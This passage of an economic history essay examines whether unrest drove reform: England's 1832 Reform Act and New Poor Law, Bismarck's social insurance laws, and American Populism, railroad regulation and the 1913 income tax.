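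According to Aidt and Franck's *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise* (2013), the threat of unrest may have won over some reluctant Whigs but seems to have hardened Tory resistance.

A majority of one was too small to get the bill through the Lords, so Grey asked the king to dissolve Parliament. The election of April to June 1831 was in effect a referendum on reform. The Whigs and their Radical allies raised their share of English seats from 42.9% to 56.6%.

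For this election, Aidt and Franck did find an effect of the Swing riots. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the results with earlier support for the Whigs and for reform. Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the Whig share. On that estimate, the riots account for roughly 5 of the 14 points the Whigs gained. Local riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, and riots more than 50 kilometres away had no clear effect.

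They then used walking time from Sevenoaks, a Kent town that had some of the first riots, as an instrument for the number of riots. The riots had spread outwards from Kent, so more distant places had fewer, and distance should not otherwise have changed how people voted between the two elections. This raised the estimate to 2.53 points per riot, enough to explain the entire Whig gain.

### Did the riots decide the outcome?

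Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that they did not. His first objection to the instrument is that constituencies in the same county are almost equally far from Sevenoaks, so they do not provide independent evidence. When his online appendix allows for this, the range of plausible effects in the simplest version of the estimate includes zero. The estimate also shrinks if distance from Sevenoaks affected voting even slightly in ways other than through the riots. Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, found that news of the riots travelled through personal and trade networks rather than transport networks, so walking time by road may be a poor guide to how the riots spread.

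The plain estimate holds up better. Saiegh tested whether it was consistent and accepted it as a reasonable measure of the average effect, about 25 seats. He then asked how many results would have changed without the riots, since an extra vote matters only if it changes the winner. He found 23 seats when counting riots within 10 kilometres and 46 when counting those within 50 kilometres.

The government won its votes on parliamentary reform by an average of 96.5. Each seat that changes sides changes the majority by two, so losing 23 seats would have reduced the average majority to 50.5, and losing 46 would have reduced it to 4.5. Saiegh concludes that the bill would have passed with or without the riots. That is convincing if the government would have lost only 23 seats, but with a loss of 46 it would have had trouble in many of the closer votes.

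He also doubts that people near the riots voted Whig out of fear. Results in boroughs with many non-resident voters, who would not have seen the local violence, shifted about as much as in boroughs where voters had to be resident, although the groups are small and the estimates imprecise. The effect was concentrated in seats where no sitting member was standing again, so the riots may have helped new candidates more than they changed the minds of voters who already had a member they knew.

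A modest local link between riots and Whig gains remains, but nobody has shown that fear of revolution caused it or that it decided whether the Reform Bill passed.

The last stage of the struggle offers the theory more support. The Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831, and Grey resigned in May 1832 when the king would not help him overcome their opposition. Protests spread through the industrial towns. The king recalled Grey and promised to create enough new peers to pass the bill, and the Tory lords let it through. But the Swing riots had ended more than a year earlier. If fear mattered in May 1832, it was mostly fear of townspeople who wanted reform, including middle-class activists, rather than of labourers who had lost work to threshing machines.

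Researchers have also looked for signs of this fear in financial markets. Aidt and Franck report a study by Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt, who found that the interest rate on British government bonds rose before the Reform Act and fell afterwards, as if investors had worried about a revolution. Cox and Saiegh (2022), in *Suffrage Reform and Financial Volatility*, attribute these changes to speculation over revolutions abroad and the instability of the government at home. After allowing for links with other markets, they found that British bonds were no more volatile than in normal times.

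One country's reform can't show whether the theory holds in general. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen compared European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions in neighbouring countries as a measure of the threat. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* summarises their finding that when one European country had a revolution, the odds that its neighbours would extend the vote were 75% higher. If the chance in an ordinary year was 4%, that would raise it to a little under 7%. This measure avoids the problem that a country's own reforms may cause or prevent unrest. But a foreign revolution can also inspire reformers, and the comparison can't fully separate that effect from rulers' fear of revolution.

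### Reform as a way to pay for police

Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, argue instead that the elite extended the vote to make repression easier. The English gentry had long opposed a professional police force because they feared the king would control it. In 1831 the Whigs put all civilian spending under Parliament's control. The Reform Act then reduced the influence of the king and his allies over elections. After both changes, taxpayers could trust their representatives to control a police force and were more willing to fund one.

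The Whigs favoured firm policing. Wellington's Tory government left the Swing riots largely to local magistrates until November 1830. Grey's Whig government then sent troops and set up special courts. In 1835 Parliament required 178 towns to elect councils and establish police forces. Two years later, policing took up 23% of the average budget in the first 81 towns to comply.

According to the online appendix to *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (2022), police spending per person grew about 77% more in towns with a typical number of arrested rioters within 30 kilometres than in towns with none. For arrests within 10 kilometres, the gap was only about 14%, so its size depends heavily on the distance used. Later spending also doesn't show what people wanted when they voted in 1831, and a frightened elite might well have chosen both to concede some power and to hire police. But the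 pattern shows that unrest can produce lasting institutions that do nothing to raise the incomes of the people who rioted.

### Who gained the vote in 1832

The Reform Act abolished many of the smallest boroughs and gave seats to the growing industrial towns and to the counties. In the boroughs, it gave the vote to men who occupied property worth at least £10 a year. In the counties, it added tenants who paid at least £50 a year in rent and some other landholders. Many of the new county voters rented their farms from large landowners, who could pressure them because voting was not secret until 1872.

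The electorate grew from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. Tribune's *The Struggle for the Great Reform Act* (2021) notes that the property rule still excluded most labourers and that the Act was the first to bar women explicitly from voting. Some poorer men lost the vote. Certain boroughs had let non-resident men vote, and the Act removed those who did not own enough property there. As a result, Cox and colleagues report, the electorate shrank in a third of the surviving boroughs.

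The Reform Act changed nothing directly for most farm labourers. It shifted power towards people with moderate amounts of property, many of whom paid the local tax that funded poor relief.

### The New Poor Law of 1834

Under the Old Poor Law, each parish taxed the occupiers of property to support its poor. Many southern parishes used the money to top up low farm wages or to support men without work in winter. Relief therefore replaced some of the income that labourers lost to threshing machines. It also meant that a farmer who bought a machine could save on wages while his neighbours helped support the men he no longer hired.

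Grey's government appointed a royal commission on the poor laws in 1832, which also looked into why labourers had joined the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck report that it attributed 300 of the 410 cases it examined to poor pay or lack of work, and the rest to agitators or beer shops. Yet in their main report in 1834, the commissioners blamed much of rural poverty on poor relief itself, arguing that topping up wages discouraged work and allowed farmers to pay less.

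Parliament accepted most of their proposals that year in the Poor Law Amendment Act. The Act grouped parishes into unions supervised by three commissioners in London. Property owners and ratepayers elected the guardians who ran each union, and the wealthier among them had several votes.

The guiding principle was "less eligibility": a person on relief should be worse off than the poorest labourer who supported himself. Able-bodied people were to receive relief only inside a workhouse, where the staff separated husbands from wives and parents from children, and made the inmates work. The commissioners intended these conditions as a test, reasoning that only someone with no alternative would enter.

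The New Poor Law was less strict in practice than planned. The Act let the London commissioners restrict payments to people living at home but did not ban such payments, and many Poor Law unions continued them, especially for the old and sick. Still, spending on poor relief fell from about £6.3 million in 1834 to about £4 million in 1837, partly because of good harvests and cheaper bread.

The Reform Act may not have been necessary for this change. Aidt and Franck point out that Whigs and Tories already agreed that the poor laws needed reform, so an unreformed Parliament might have passed something similar. But the new voters had little reason to object to a law that was expected to lower their taxes, and the labourers had no votes to resist it with. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a wider franchise leads to redistribution because the new voters are poor enough to benefit, whereas the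 voters of 1832 would mostly have had to pay for it.

Later governments replaced the New Poor Law piece by piece with pensions and social insurance, but Parliament did not abolish the last of it until 1948, more than a century after the riots.

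## Social insurance in industrial Germany, 1878–1911

In the 1880s, Germany introduced the first national system of compulsory insurance for workers against sickness, accidents, disability and old age. Its government feared the workers, as England's had when labourers rioted in 1830, but the English labourers ended up with harsher poor relief. Otto von Bismarck, the conservative chancellor who introduced the insurance, had outlawed the socialists' organisations in 1878 and hoped that insurance would win over their voters. The system lasted and other countries imitated it, but the socialists kept gaining votes.

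### Repression and reform

Germany industrialised later than Britain, but quickly. In *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, Kersting (2025) calculates that industrial employment in the average constituency of Prussia, by far the largest German state, grew by 63% between 1867 and 1882. The new workers were concentrated in places such as the Ruhr coalfield, Silesia and Berlin.

Real wages rose over the following decades, and pay did not collapse as it had for the handloom weavers. The main danger for workers was losing their wages altogether. A factory worker who was too ill, injured or old to work often had only poor relief to live on, and he lost his vote if he accepted it.

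After Germany unified in 1871, nearly all men over 25 could vote for the Reichstag, the national parliament. But the Reichstag could not dismiss the chancellor, who answered to the emperor. Two workers' parties merged in 1875 on a programme that combined practical demands, such as a ten-hour day, with the abolition of private property. The socialists' share of the vote rose from 3% in 1871 to 9% in 1877.

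In 1878 two men separately tried to kill Emperor William I. Bismarck blamed the socialists without clear evidence and called an election. That October the new Reichstag passed the Anti-Socialist Law, which banned socialist societies, meetings, newspapers and fundraising, and let the police expel agitators from some districts. Within a year the authorities had closed more than 200 associations, many of them singing groups and other social clubs. Courts sentenced about 1,500 people to a total of more than 800 years in prison before the law lapsed in 1890, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Anti-Socialist Law (October 21, 1878)*. But socialists could still stand for the Reichstag as individuals, so elections became their main legal platform.

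The government presented insurance as the other half of the same policy. In an 1881 message to the Reichstag, the emperor said that repression alone would not cure social ills and that the state must also improve workers' welfare. In *Social Insurance in Germany 1883-1911*, Dawson recalls Bismarck telling him privately that his idea was "to bribe the working classes, or, if you like, to win them over". In 1884 Bismarck told the Reichstag that even the modest reforms so far would not have happened if many people had not feared social democracy. This statement is better evidence for the threat-of-revolution theory than Earl Grey's speeches, because Bismarck was admitting that his opponents deserved some of the credit.

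Bismarck could draw on existing models. Prussian miners had long run mutual aid funds, and an 1854 law made these compulsory in mining and required owners to pay at least half as much as the miners. By the mid-1870s, Germany had about 12,000 benefit societies with more than two million members. As in Kingdon's account of policy windows, a workable proposal had existed for decades before politicians had a pressing reason to adopt it.

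### The three insurance laws

| | Sickness | Accident | Old age and disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 1883 | 1884 | 1889 |
| In force | December 1884 | October 1885 | January 1891 |
| Coverage at first | Most industrial workers | Workers in factories, mines and other dangerous trades | Most wage earners over 16, including farm workers and servants |
| Contributions | Workers two-thirds, employers one-third | Employers only | Workers and employers equally, with a state supplement to each pension |
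| Main benefits | Medical care, and at least half the local wage for up to 13 weeks | After 13 weeks, up to two-thirds of previous earnings | A pension at 70, or earlier for those no longer able to earn a living |

Germany originally set its pension age at 70, and Bismarck was 74 when the law passed. The Social Security Administration's *Otto von Bismarck* describes the story that Germany chose 65 because he was 65 as a persistent myth. Deutschlandmuseum's *The origin of statutory retirement insurance* notes that average life expectancy was only about 40, so few people lived to collect a pension. However, infant deaths pulled that average down, and people who reached working age had a much better chance of living to 70 than it suggests. Still, for most workers the disability pension was the more valuable promise.

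Old-age pensions were small. The state paid 50 marks a year towards each one, and the rest depended on the worker's contributions. For someone with a full record of 1,410 weeks, the formula was

pension = 50 marks + 1,410 × weekly credit

The weekly credit ranged from 0.04 marks in the lowest of four wage classes to 0.10 in the highest, which gave pensions of 106 to 191 marks a year. Workers at one steel firm in Remscheid earned an average of 1,080 marks in 1885, so even the highest pension was less than a fifth of their pay. A pension could supplement savings or help from relatives, but few people could live on it alone.

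### Heavy industry and accident insurance

Large employers had their own reasons to want accident insurance. Under an 1871 law, workers injured in factories and mines had to prove negligence to get compensation, often in a long and expensive lawsuit. Employers disliked the law too, because a single large award could ruin a small firm. In the late 1870s, politicians discussed making it easier for workers to win. In 1880, Louis Baare, who ran the Bochumer Verein steelworks in the Ruhr, proposed compulsory insurance instead, and the government drew on his plan.

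The main dispute was over who would pay. Bismarck's first bill, in 1881, would have charged employers two-thirds of the cost for most workers. The local poor-relief authority would have paid the remaining third for those earning less than 750 marks a year, while better-paid workers would have contributed a third or a half themselves. When a Reichstag committee put the whole cost on employers, Bismarck withdrew the bill. A second bill failed in 1882 because he still insisted on a state subsidy and control by officials.

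The law of 1884 made employers pay the full cost of the scheme but let them run it through mutual associations organised by industry. Employers avoided most lawsuits and shared the risk of a bad accident. The associations collected only enough each year to cover that year's payments, so the cost started low and grew as pensions accumulated. In mining it rose from 0.82% of wages in 1886 to 2.94% in 1909.

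Employers paid less for accidents than the law appears to require, because the sickness funds covered injured workers for the first thirteen weeks and workers supplied two-thirds of those funds' income. In 1910 employers reported 672,961 accidents, and the associations began paying compensation for 132,064, about one in five. Most of the other injuries presumably healed within thirteen weeks.

Insurance also interfered less with how factories were run than Britain's Factory Acts did. Bismarck resisted stricter factory inspection and limits on adults' working hours, and the Reichstag did not pass a substantial law on working conditions until 1891, after he had left office.

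### How much was redistribution?

By 1911 German employers generally estimated that the three schemes cost them about 4% of their wage bill. Dawson's figures imply that industrial workers paid roughly 3% of their wages, so employers nominally covered a little over half the cost.

Employers may not have borne the full cost of their contributions, because they could offset some of it by offering smaller pay rises. Workers would then have paid part of the employers' share as well as their own. Kersting found no clear difference in wage growth between industries where many workers gained insurance in the 1880s and industries where few did. But he had figures for only nine industries over five years, too few to detect a shift of one or two per cent.

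Sickness insurance had no state subsidy and mostly moved money from healthy workers to sick ones. Accident insurance did more to shift costs onto employers, at least for serious injuries. The state's 50-mark pension supplement favoured low-paid workers, as it made up 47% of the smallest full pension and 26% of the largest. But the imperial government raised most of its revenue from customs and excise duties, including a tariff on grain, so workers helped pay for the supplement through the price of bread.

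Workers therefore mostly insured one another, with some transfer from employers and a little from taxpayers. The system left ownership and bargaining power in the factories almost unchanged. But the law also compelled the healthy to share costs with the sick on a scale that voluntary funds had never managed. Its benefits also went beyond cash. Kersting cites research by Stefan Bauernschuster and colleagues finding that health insurance reduced deaths among blue-collar workers, mainly through better medical care.

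### Did insurance weaken the socialists?

The socialists won 6.1% of the national vote in 1881, before the insurance laws. They won 9.7% in 1884, 10.1% in 1887 and 19.7% in 1890, when they received more votes than any other party. Bismarck had failed to shrink the party, but these totals can't show whether insurance slowed or sped up its growth, because the industrial workforce was growing too.

Kersting separates the two using the insurance that existed before 1883. About 35% of Prussia's blue-collar workers belonged to a fund by then, including 61% in textiles but only 18% in building and woodworking. The new law therefore changed a great deal in some constituencies and little in others. He compares 229 Prussian constituencies over the seven elections from 1874 to 1890 and adjusts for the share of blue-collar workers in each, since places with more of them were likely to vote socialist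 anyway.

Before the reform, the socialist vote followed much the same trend whether a constituency would later have many newly insured workers or few. The trends then separated. In 1884 each extra percentage point of the population that gained insurance was associated with 0.745 more points for the socialists. The share gaining insurance had a standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between constituencies, of 2.15 points. A constituency that far above the average therefore gained an extra

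2.15 × 0.745 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The average socialist gain since 1881 was 2.05 points, so Kersting describes the effect as about 80% of the increase. The same calculation for 1890 gives 3.1 points, about a third of the average gain of 9.7 since 1881. Neither figure measures how much of the party's total growth insurance caused, because the method compares constituencies with one another and misses any effect the laws had everywhere. Kersting acknowledges that he can't say how the socialists would have done without the reform. The effect was strongest in places with many building and clothing workers, so something else that happened in those trades after 1881 could have contributed, although he found no sign that migration or faster job growth did.

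The socialists made their first gains in the 1884 election, before sickness insurance began, so gratitude or disappointment over the benefits can't explain them. Kersting argues that voters credited the socialists with forcing the government to act. The party campaigned as the choice for anyone who wanted real social reform, and later quoted Bismarck's admission that fear of social democracy had led to the laws. A confidential police report in 1886 gave a similar explanation for the party's growing influence.

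The law also gave the socialists something legal to organise. Workers could join an independent mutual fund instead of a public or company one, and the party held more than 1,000 events to promote these funds. About 800,000 people belonged to them in 1885, almost a fifth of all insured workers, even though employers did not contribute and members paid more.

There is also little sign that repression made up for this. Kersting found no fall in the socialist vote in constituencies where the authorities had banned an organisation. But he cites a study by Henry Thomson that found that expelling socialist leaders from cities did reduce the vote.

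Bismarck may have come closer to another goal, making the workers' movement less revolutionary. In the mid-1880s, 19 of the 24 socialists in the Reichstag were willing to support a government subsidy for steamships, partly because it would create shipyard jobs. Historians such as Hans-Ulrich Wehler credit social insurance with tying workers to the state and point to the socialists' support for the war in 1914. But elected politicians often become more willing to compromise, and wages and union membership were rising too, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from insurance.

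### Britain's National Insurance Act of 1911

David Lloyd George, Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, visited Germany in 1908 to study its insurance system. In 1911 the Liberal government passed the National Insurance Act. As in Germany, membership was compulsory for most employees, employers deducted workers' contributions from their wages, and existing societies administered many of the benefits. Britain also recorded payments with stamps on a card, as the German pension scheme did.

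Higher-paid German workers contributed more and received larger benefits, whereas under Britain's National Insurance Act of 1911 most men paid a flat 4 pence a week. Their employers added 3 pence, and the state covered two-ninths of the cost of men's benefits. The lowest-paid adults contributed nothing. A sick man received medical care and 10 shillings a week for up to 26 weeks, according to the US Bureau of Labor's *British National Insurance Act, 1911* (1912). The flat rate took a larger share of a labourer's wages than of a skilled worker's, but both received the same sick pay. Dawson estimated that German employers and workers carried about twice the burden of their British counterparts.

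Britain introduced its own pension in 1908 rather than copying Germany's. It was paid for entirely from taxes and available to poorer people from the age of 70. Britain's 1911 Act also included unemployment insurance in seven trades, among them building, shipbuilding and engineering. Workers and employers each paid 2.5 pence a week, and the state added a third of their combined contributions. A man out of work could claim 7 shillings a week for up to 15 weeks a year. Germany had no national scheme for the unemployed until 1927.

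Britain adopted national health insurance about 130 years after cotton factories spread in the 1780s. Germany did so perhaps thirty years after its heavy industry began to grow rapidly in the 1850s, so the time since industrialization can't by itself explain when a country adopted insurance.

### Why the insurance laws lasted

The German laws show that a lasting redistributive institution can come from a largely undemocratic state whose rulers want to protect their own position. But elections mattered, because Bismarck had to get his bills through a Reichstag that most men could vote for, and its members rewrote the accident law against his wishes.

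The insurance survived because it gained defenders Bismarck had not intended to help. Contributors had a legal claim to benefits they had helped pay for. Workers also held most of the seats on the boards of the local sickness funds, since they paid most of the contributions. The socialists had voted against all three laws in the 1880s, partly because they wanted more generous ones. By 1914, tens of thousands of workers and social democrats held positions in the insurance funds and other welfare bodies, according to *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008).

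Bismarck lost office in March 1890, a month after the socialists' election success, and the Anti-Socialist Law expired that September. Later governments extended the insurance to more workers and in 1911 added pensions for widows and orphans. Bismarck had created the system to stop the socialists, but they kept it when they took power after revolution ended the monarchy in 1918.

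## American railroads, the People's Party and the income tax, 1870–1913

American farmers and their allies founded the People's Party, whose members were known as Populists, in 1892. The party collapsed after losing the presidential election of 1896, unlike Germany's socialists, who kept growing after Bismarck enacted part of what their voters wanted. But by 1913 Republicans and Democrats had enacted two reforms close to the Populists' demands, a graduated federal income tax and real powers over railroad rates. There is fairly good evidence linking railroads to votes for the party, but it is harder to show that those votes led to the income tax.

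### How cheap freight could hurt a farmer

The United States had about 53,000 miles of railroad in 1870 and more than 160,000 in 1890. *Populism and the First Wave of Globalization* (Klein, Persson and Sharp, 2023) uses estimates that moving a ton of goods one mile cost 23.1 cents by wagon and 0.63 cents by rail. At those rates, moving goods ten miles by wagon cost as much as moving them 367 miles by rail.

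Suppose a farmer can grow a bushel of wheat for 70 cents and sells it in a nearby town. Farmers farther west can grow a bushel for 40 cents, but shipping it to the town costs 60 cents, so the local farmer can charge up to $1 and make a profit of 30 cents. A new railroad then cuts the freight to 20 cents. Western wheat now reaches the town for 60 cents, and the local farmer can't match that price, so he loses his 30-cent profit. Buyers save 40 cents. The country is 10 cents a bushel better off, because growing and shipping the wheat costs 60 cents instead of 70, but nobody compensates the farmer.

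The real gains were large. Klein and colleagues cite an estimate that cheaper transport raised the real value of American crops by 1.46% a year between 1880 and 1920. They also cite Xu, who found that tougher competition offset more than half the benefit of better access to markets, and that less efficient counties could end up worse off.

The wheat example fits eastern farmers better than it fits most Populists, who were strongest on the Great Plains, in the mountain states and in parts of the South. Eastern farmers could switch to supplying nearby cities with milk or vegetables, an option Plains farmers didn't have. Railroads gave Plains farmers access to foreign buyers, but the farmers received the world price minus freight, and wheat in the Dakotas sold for as much as 30% less than in New York. Local newspapers printed both prices, so farmers could see the gap.

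Economic historians dispute whether these farmers were getting poorer. In a 1995 survey of economists who belonged to the Economic History Association, 22% agreed that the midwestern protests were a reaction to farmers' worsening economic position, and 52% disagreed. Crop prices fell, and so did the prices of what farmers bought, but their debts did not. A farmer who borrowed $1,000 when wheat sold for $1 a bushel owed the equivalent of 1,000 bushels. If the price then fell to 50 cents, he owed the equivalent of 2,000. The Populists therefore wanted the government to coin unlimited silver as well as gold, which would have increased the money supply and raised prices.

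### Competition, world trade or bad forecasts?

Anelli, Morelli and Pappalettera (2026), in *Railroads and the Silver Shoes of Populism*, treat the railroads as a shock to competition between counties. They measure how much railroads, by cutting transport costs, changed the competitive pressure each county faced from all other counties between 1870 and 1890. By this measure, a county could become more exposed without getting any new track, if lines built elsewhere brought distant crops to the markets where its farmers sold.

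They then compare this exposure with the 1894 congressional election results. The People's Party's vote share was nearly 3 percentage points higher in a county one standard deviation more exposed. The effect was concentrated in counties that specialised in a few crops, where a new competitor could hurt most farmers at once. Anelli and colleagues argue that voters who no longer expected to win from the market turned from politicians who asked for discretion to those who committed to particular policies.

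World trade matters more in the account of Han and Milner (2026), in *The First Wave of Globalization and Electoral Populism in the United States*. They measure each county's access to ports, counting a port for more if it handled more foreign trade and for less if it was expensive to reach:

access = sum over all ports of [port's trade ÷ (1 + *f* ÷ 38.7)^3.05]

Here *f* is the cost in dollars of shipping a ton to the port, and $38.70 is the average value of a ton of goods. Cutting the cost of shipping to New York from $10 to $5 a ton would raise New York's contribution to a county's access by about 39%.

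Han and Milner track county votes in presidential, House and governors' elections from 1870 to 1900. In presidential elections, a one-standard-deviation increase in port access was associated with a 2.4-percentage-point increase in the vote share of populist parties, which averaged 8%, or about 1.8 points after all their adjustments. Better access was also associated with falling prices for the crops a county grew, as harvests from Argentina, Russia and elsewhere reached the same buyers.

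These two explanations are hard to tell apart because both depend on the same fall in freight costs. Ports were also the biggest cities, and Han and Milner acknowledge that their measure partly reflects access to domestic customers. They describe their result as an association rather than proof of cause.

Klein and colleagues compared counties in the 1892 presidential election and found that the Populist vote was higher where shipping to New York cost more. Where the cost was twice as high, the Populist share was 14 points higher. This result and Han and Milner's can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because Han and Milner compare a county with itself over time, while Klein and colleagues compare it with others in the same state. A county on the Plains could have paid much less for freight than in 1870 and still have paid more than most. Klein and colleagues also found slightly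 more Populist votes where freight costs had fallen furthest in the 1880s, which fits Han and Milner's result.

The economist Stephen DeCanio emphasises farmers' mistakes about future prices. Farmers choose their crops months before they sell them, so a farmer who expects a good price for wheat will have planted too much of it if corn does better. *Populism and Its Discontents, 1882-1906* (2025) estimates the income lost through such errors in wheat and cotton states. The errors peaked in the 1890s, when the People's Party was strongest, and the losses were substantial compared with those from weather and pests. Halcoussis (1996), in *Economic Losses Due to Forecasting Error and the U.S. Populist Movement*, had found a similar rise and fall in Kansas. The timing is consistent with these losses adding to support for the party, but a banking panic in 1893 began a severe depression that probably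 also made prices harder to predict. DeCanio does not offer his model as a predictor of votes, so it can't explain why one county voted Populist and a neighbouring county did not.

### From state rate limits to federal regulation

Railroads had already spread through much of the East by the 1850s, but the Populists were reacting to the later expansion in the West, so 1870 is a reasonable date from which to count the lags.

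| Measure | Main terms | Years after 1870 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois grain storage law, 1871 | At most 2 cents a bushel for the first 30 days | 1 | Supreme Court upheld it in 1877 |
| Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | "Reasonable and just" railroad rates, with no figure | 17 | Courts weakened it in the 1890s |
| Federal income tax, 1894 | 2% on income above $4,000 | 24 | Supreme Court struck it down in 1895 |
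| Hepburn Act, 1906 | Federal commission could set maximum railroad rates | 36 | Congress largely freed rates in 1980 |
| Sixteenth Amendment and income tax, 1913 | 1% above $3,000 for a single person, rising to 7% above $500,000 | 43 | The amendment is still in force |

Farmers won their first laws in the states. The Grange, a farmers' association founded in 1867, and local merchants campaigned against high charges, and between 1871 and 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin regulated railroads or grain warehouses. But after the railroads lobbied against them, Wisconsin repealed its strict limits on freight charges in 1876 and Iowa repealed its own in 1878.

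State regulation also had a legal limit. The Wabash railroad charged 25 cents per 100 pounds to carry goods to New York from Gilman, Illinois, but only 15 cents from Peoria, which was 86 miles farther away. Illinois tried to stop this, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate journeys that crossed its borders.

Congress acted within months of the ruling. According to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*, members had introduced more than 150 bills on the subject over nearly twenty years, so many proposals already existed when the ruling made action urgent. The Act banned secret rebates and agreements between railroads to share traffic or profits, and generally prohibited charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one on the same line. A new Interstate Commerce Commission could reject an unjust rate but could not set a new one.

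Farmers deserve only part of the credit for the Interstate Commerce Act. University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act* notes that both major parties and interest groups in every region supported it. Congress passed it five years before the People's Party existed. Two Supreme Court decisions in 1897 confirmed that the commission could not set rates and left its rule on short trips almost useless. Theodore Roosevelt, a Republican president, secured rate-setting power for the commission in 1906.

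### The Omaha platform and the tax of 1894

The People's Party adopted its platform in Omaha, Nebraska, on July 4, 1892. The party warned that the railroads "will either own the people or the people must own the railroads", and demanded public ownership of railroads, telegraphs and telephones. It also wanted unlimited silver coinage, the secret ballot and a graduated income tax, with higher rates on larger incomes. The platform gave no rates or threshold for the tax. A resolution in the text reproduced by Hanover College called for using the revenue to reduce existing taxes on domestic industry rather than to pay benefits.

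The party's presidential candidate, James Weaver, won 8.5% of the vote that November. The University of Texas's *The Plight of Farmers and the Rise of Populism* counts ten Populists elected to the House of Representatives and five to the Senate. They could support an income tax but had far too few votes to pass one by themselves.

The Democrats enacted an income tax in August 1894, two years after the Omaha convention. They had won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1892 on a promise to cut tariffs, which supplied much of the government's revenue and made manufactured goods more expensive for farmers. The depression had also left a deficit. Democrats from the South and West, including William Jennings Bryan of Nebraska, added the income tax to the tariff bill to replace some of the lost revenue.

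The tax was a flat 2% on corporate profits and on personal income above $4,000. Someone with $10,000 a year would have owed $120. The $4,000 threshold meant that fewer than one household in a hundred would have paid, so the tax would have fallen almost entirely on the rich even without graduated rates.

Congress had a precedent in the income tax it had levied to pay for the Civil War and let expire in 1872. The Supreme Court had upheld that tax, but in 1895, in *Pollock v. Farmers' Loan & Trust Company*, it ruled five to four that a tax on income from property was a "direct" tax. The Constitution required Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population, which made an income tax unworkable. If two states with equal populations each had to supply $1 million, and taxable incomes came to $100 million in one and $25 million in the other, the rate would have to be 1% in the richer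 state and 4% in the poorer one.

Justice Stephen Field wrote that the tax would lead to "a war of the poor against the rich". The ruling protected income from land, stocks and bonds for eighteen years, and only a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Court could undo it. This comes close to entrenchment, but five judges imposed the rule, and it is hard to say how much the new industrial fortunes influenced them.

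### Why the People's Party disappeared

In 1896 the Democrats nominated Bryan for president on a platform that called for free silver and criticised the *Pollock* decision. The Populists endorsed him rather than split the vote, but the Republican William McKinley won by 51% to 47%. Bryan did poorly in manufacturing areas, according to research summarised in de Bromhead and O'Rourke's *Should history change the way we think about populism?* Industrial workers bought food rather than selling it, so they had less to gain from higher farm prices.

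Anelli and colleagues argue that the People's Party ended because the major parties absorbed its demands. In their account, the major parties could do this credibly because the government still had the fiscal and institutional room to act on those demands. Voters regained trust in ordinary politicians, and the movement dissolved. Anelli and colleagues suggest that governments lack this room today, which may be why modern populist movements have lasted longer.

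The order of events counts against this explanation. When the party collapsed, the income tax had been struck down, free silver had just lost and the railroad commission was about to lose its main powers in court. The Democrats had adopted Populist promises but had not delivered them. By endorsing Bryan, the Populists had also given their voters little reason to keep a separate party. Crop prices began to recover in 1897, partly because new gold discoveries increased the money supply without silver.

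In the South, opponents of the People's Party also used force. Delear (2018) argues that a wave of violence largely silenced the party in Texas, and that changes to the voting laws then made its defeat permanent. De Bromhead and O'Rourke describe how a terrorist campaign ended a successful alliance of black and white voters in Grimes County, Texas, although many white Populists elsewhere supported segregation. Renewed trust in a major party cannot explain why the Populists lost the votes of people who were no longer allowed to vote.

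Iowa is better evidence for absorption. Klein and colleagues cite the historian Jeffrey Ostler, who found that both major parties there responded to farmers with state reforms, which left little room for a third party. The Populists did better in other states with similar farms, where the major parties did less for farmers.

### Who won the Sixteenth Amendment?

Congress took up the income tax again in 1909, during another fight over tariffs. Prices had been rising for more than a decade, and many voters blamed import duties. Democrats and a group of progressive Republicans, mostly from the Midwest, had nearly enough votes in the Senate to add an income tax to the tariff bill and challenge the Court to reject it again.

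President William Howard Taft and the Republican leader in the Senate, Nelson Aldrich, offered a compromise. Congress would tax corporations at 1% of profits above $5,000 and send the states a constitutional amendment allowing a tax on incomes "without apportionment among the several States". Aldrich said openly that he supported the corporation tax to defeat the income tax. Three-quarters of the states had to ratify the amendment, and many conservatives expected it to fail.

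They had misjudged the next elections. Democrats made large gains in 1910, including in state legislatures, and in 1912 Roosevelt's Progressive Party split the Republican vote. The amendment took effect in February 1913. That October, Democrats combined an income tax with a tariff cut, as they had in 1894.

The Populists had some part in this, having made a graduated income tax a national demand. Bryan, whom the Democrats nominated for president three times, helped keep it in the party's politics. Support for the tax was again strongest in the South and West. History Matters' *The Omaha Platform* lists it among several Populist proposals that later reformers enacted, along with the secret ballot and the direct election of senators.

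But the idea of an income tax was older than the People's Party, and the tariff gave Democrats a reason to want one with or without the Populists. The Progressives also brought in urban voters whom Bryan had failed to win in 1896. An amendment was needed only because of *Pollock*, and an ordinary law would have been enough if one more justice had voted the other way in 1895. The farmers' movement probably made an income tax more likely and may have brought the first attempt forward. The evidence does not support treating the amendment as a delayed Populist victory, let alone as a direct result of the railroads.

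The demands most closely tied to the railroad shock did worse. Congress never adopted permanent public ownership of the main railroads or unlimited silver coinage, and the income tax did not compensate farmers who had lost income to distant competitors. Fewer than 400,000 people filed returns for 1913, and the tax raised little until rates rose sharply during the First World War. The amendment removed the apportionment rule only for taxes on income, so a federal tax on owning stock, including stock in AI companies, could still be challenged as unconstitutional.

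## Public ownership of new income in Norway, Alaska and Sweden, 1906–1992

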